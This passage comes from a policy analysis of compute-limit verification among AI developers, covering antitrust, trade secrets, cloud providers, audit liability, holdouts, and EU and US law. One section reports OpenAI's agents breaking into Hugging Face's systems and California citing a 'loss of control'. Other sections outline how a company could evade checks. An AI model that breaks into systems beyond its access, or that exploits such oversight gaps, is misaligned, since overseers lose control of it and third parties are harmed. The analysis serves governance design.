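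The material that OpenAI provides could support a form of recomputation, because an assessor with a saved model, the training data and the code has most of what it needs to replay a segment of training. METR's assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Replaying part of that run would be a useful test, since Shavit did not resolve how to commit to training data that a model produces as it learns. However, METR's task as described is to study alignment and monitoring, not to measure compute.

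### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to slow AI development may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to restrict output without weighing its benefits. A cap on training restricts research rather than sales, so a court might weigh its benefits, but the companies could not be sure it would.

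AI companies could not rely on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court decided a case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful. Companies have also faced antitrust action over slowing research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. A company that loses a private antitrust suit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

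Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private suits. It would be safer for Congress to pass an exemption or impose the limit itself. Competitors are allowed to lobby together for such a law, so the July letter's appeal to the government carries much less risk than a private agreement would.

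Antitrust law is more lenient toward companies that jointly build verification equipment than toward companies that agree to limit compute. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the companies have notified the government. Several companies could therefore develop network taps together before anyone agreed on a limit. Reporting only a pass or fail would also reduce the antitrust risk. Exact figures on a rival's compute could reveal when its next model was due, and competitors who exchange such plans risk a separate antitrust case.

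### Secrets of the company and its customers

Trade-secret law requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep their information secret, but a company can normally share a secret under a confidentiality contract without losing legal protection. The practical problem is that people cannot unlearn what they have seen. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it can share details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. A verifier would need the architecture to rerun a model, so METR's normal access would not be enough for recomputation.

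A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that disputes arise because the same information can be both valuable property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, Anthropic lists compute among the things it cannot publish for commercial reasons, but any limit on training would depend on it.

Verification can also expose customers' secrets, because the verifier's machines need the customer's request to rerun a reply, and that request may contain medical records or another company's plans. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose, but how far it covers conversations with AI models is unsettled.

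Companies could ask customers for permission to check their replies, but some would refuse. If those customers accounted for 30% of replies and the verifier had to skip them, a company could hide a forbidden job there, and checking the rest would never reveal it. More customers might agree if the checks ran on an audit cluster that releases only verdicts. Companies could also begin by verifying training runs, which usually involve fewer customer secrets.

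### The owners of the chips

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer cannot let a competitor's engineers install taps on the provider's network, especially if the same links carry other customers' traffic, so the provider would have to join the agreement. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord.

Cloud providers could also help with verification, because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the opening example takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A developer could not easily hide that much usage from its provider, and the provider could confirm the total without reading the customer's data.

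A cloud provider's bill doesn't show what the chips computed. A developer could rent 6,000 chips from each of five providers, so that none of them saw the full size of the run. Somebody would have to add up the providers' records, and the providers are not neutral, because they earn more from larger runs and Google both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Google, Meta and xAI also run large data centres of their own, where there is no outside provider to confirm how many chips they use.

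### What a finding can cost

An audit can create evidence against the company that paid for it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. In a lawsuit like that, an audit report could show that a company knew about a flaw and didn't fix it.

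METR may not see Anthropic's privileged documents, partly because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider usually loses the right to keep that advice out of court.

Compute checks would add many ambiguous findings. In the earlier example, an honest prover produced 3.2 false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. A plaintiff could ask for the record of every one. The auditor might also be sued, either by the company over a false accusation or by investors over a missed violation.

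A law could reduce these risks by rewarding honest reports. Since the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency has lowered penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A similar rule for AI would make companies less afraid of audits, but it would have to cover private lawsuits to remove most of the risk.

### The company that stays out

Even a legal and well-audited agreement would leave its members exposed to any company that refused to join. Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it earns 3 and the other earns 10. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

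A contract that penalises cheating can give both companies a reason to comply. A company that expects its rival to slow down gains 2 by cheating, but with a 90% chance of detection and a penalty of 3, the expected penalty is 2.7. A third company that has not signed faces no penalty and can overtake them both. The agreement would therefore have to include every company close to the frontier, or a law would have to bind those that stayed out.

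One of IFP's criteria for new policies is that they should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A national law would meet this criterion within the United States but would not bind developers in China. Amodei therefore calls for both a slower pace and continued controls on chip exports, to protect the American lead while companies slow down.

### What public law could supply

The European Union already has some power to inspect AI models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if the Commission is investigating serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,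 whichever is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission learns about compute mainly from what providers declare. A provider must notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and its technical documents must state the computing resources used for training. The Commission could use its powers under the Act to question a suspicious figure, but its evaluation power covers only models, not everything that runs in a data centre. A company that trained a model in secret and never offered it in Europe would probably not be checked at all.

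American states are moving in a similar direction. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the opening example, but it relies on developers to count the FLOP themselves. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires the annual independent audits due from 2028.

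The Illinois audits appear to cover compute use only when an auditor needs the records to check something else. They are also annual, so a company could start and finish the three-month run in the opening example between two audits. An auditor would find the run only if the company had to commit to its records during the year and could not leave out a cluster.

In November, Amodei called for legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems develop their successors without people. Such a limit would probably need compute verification, because an inspector would have to know how much chip time a company's AI systems were spending on research.

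IFP proposes building the tools first, through a consortium led jointly by industry and CAISI, the government's evaluation centre. The consortium would develop verification technology, set up shared hardware testbeds and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. Companies could try to cheat one another there without exposing their customers or their best models. They would also face less antitrust risk than if they agreed privately to slow down.
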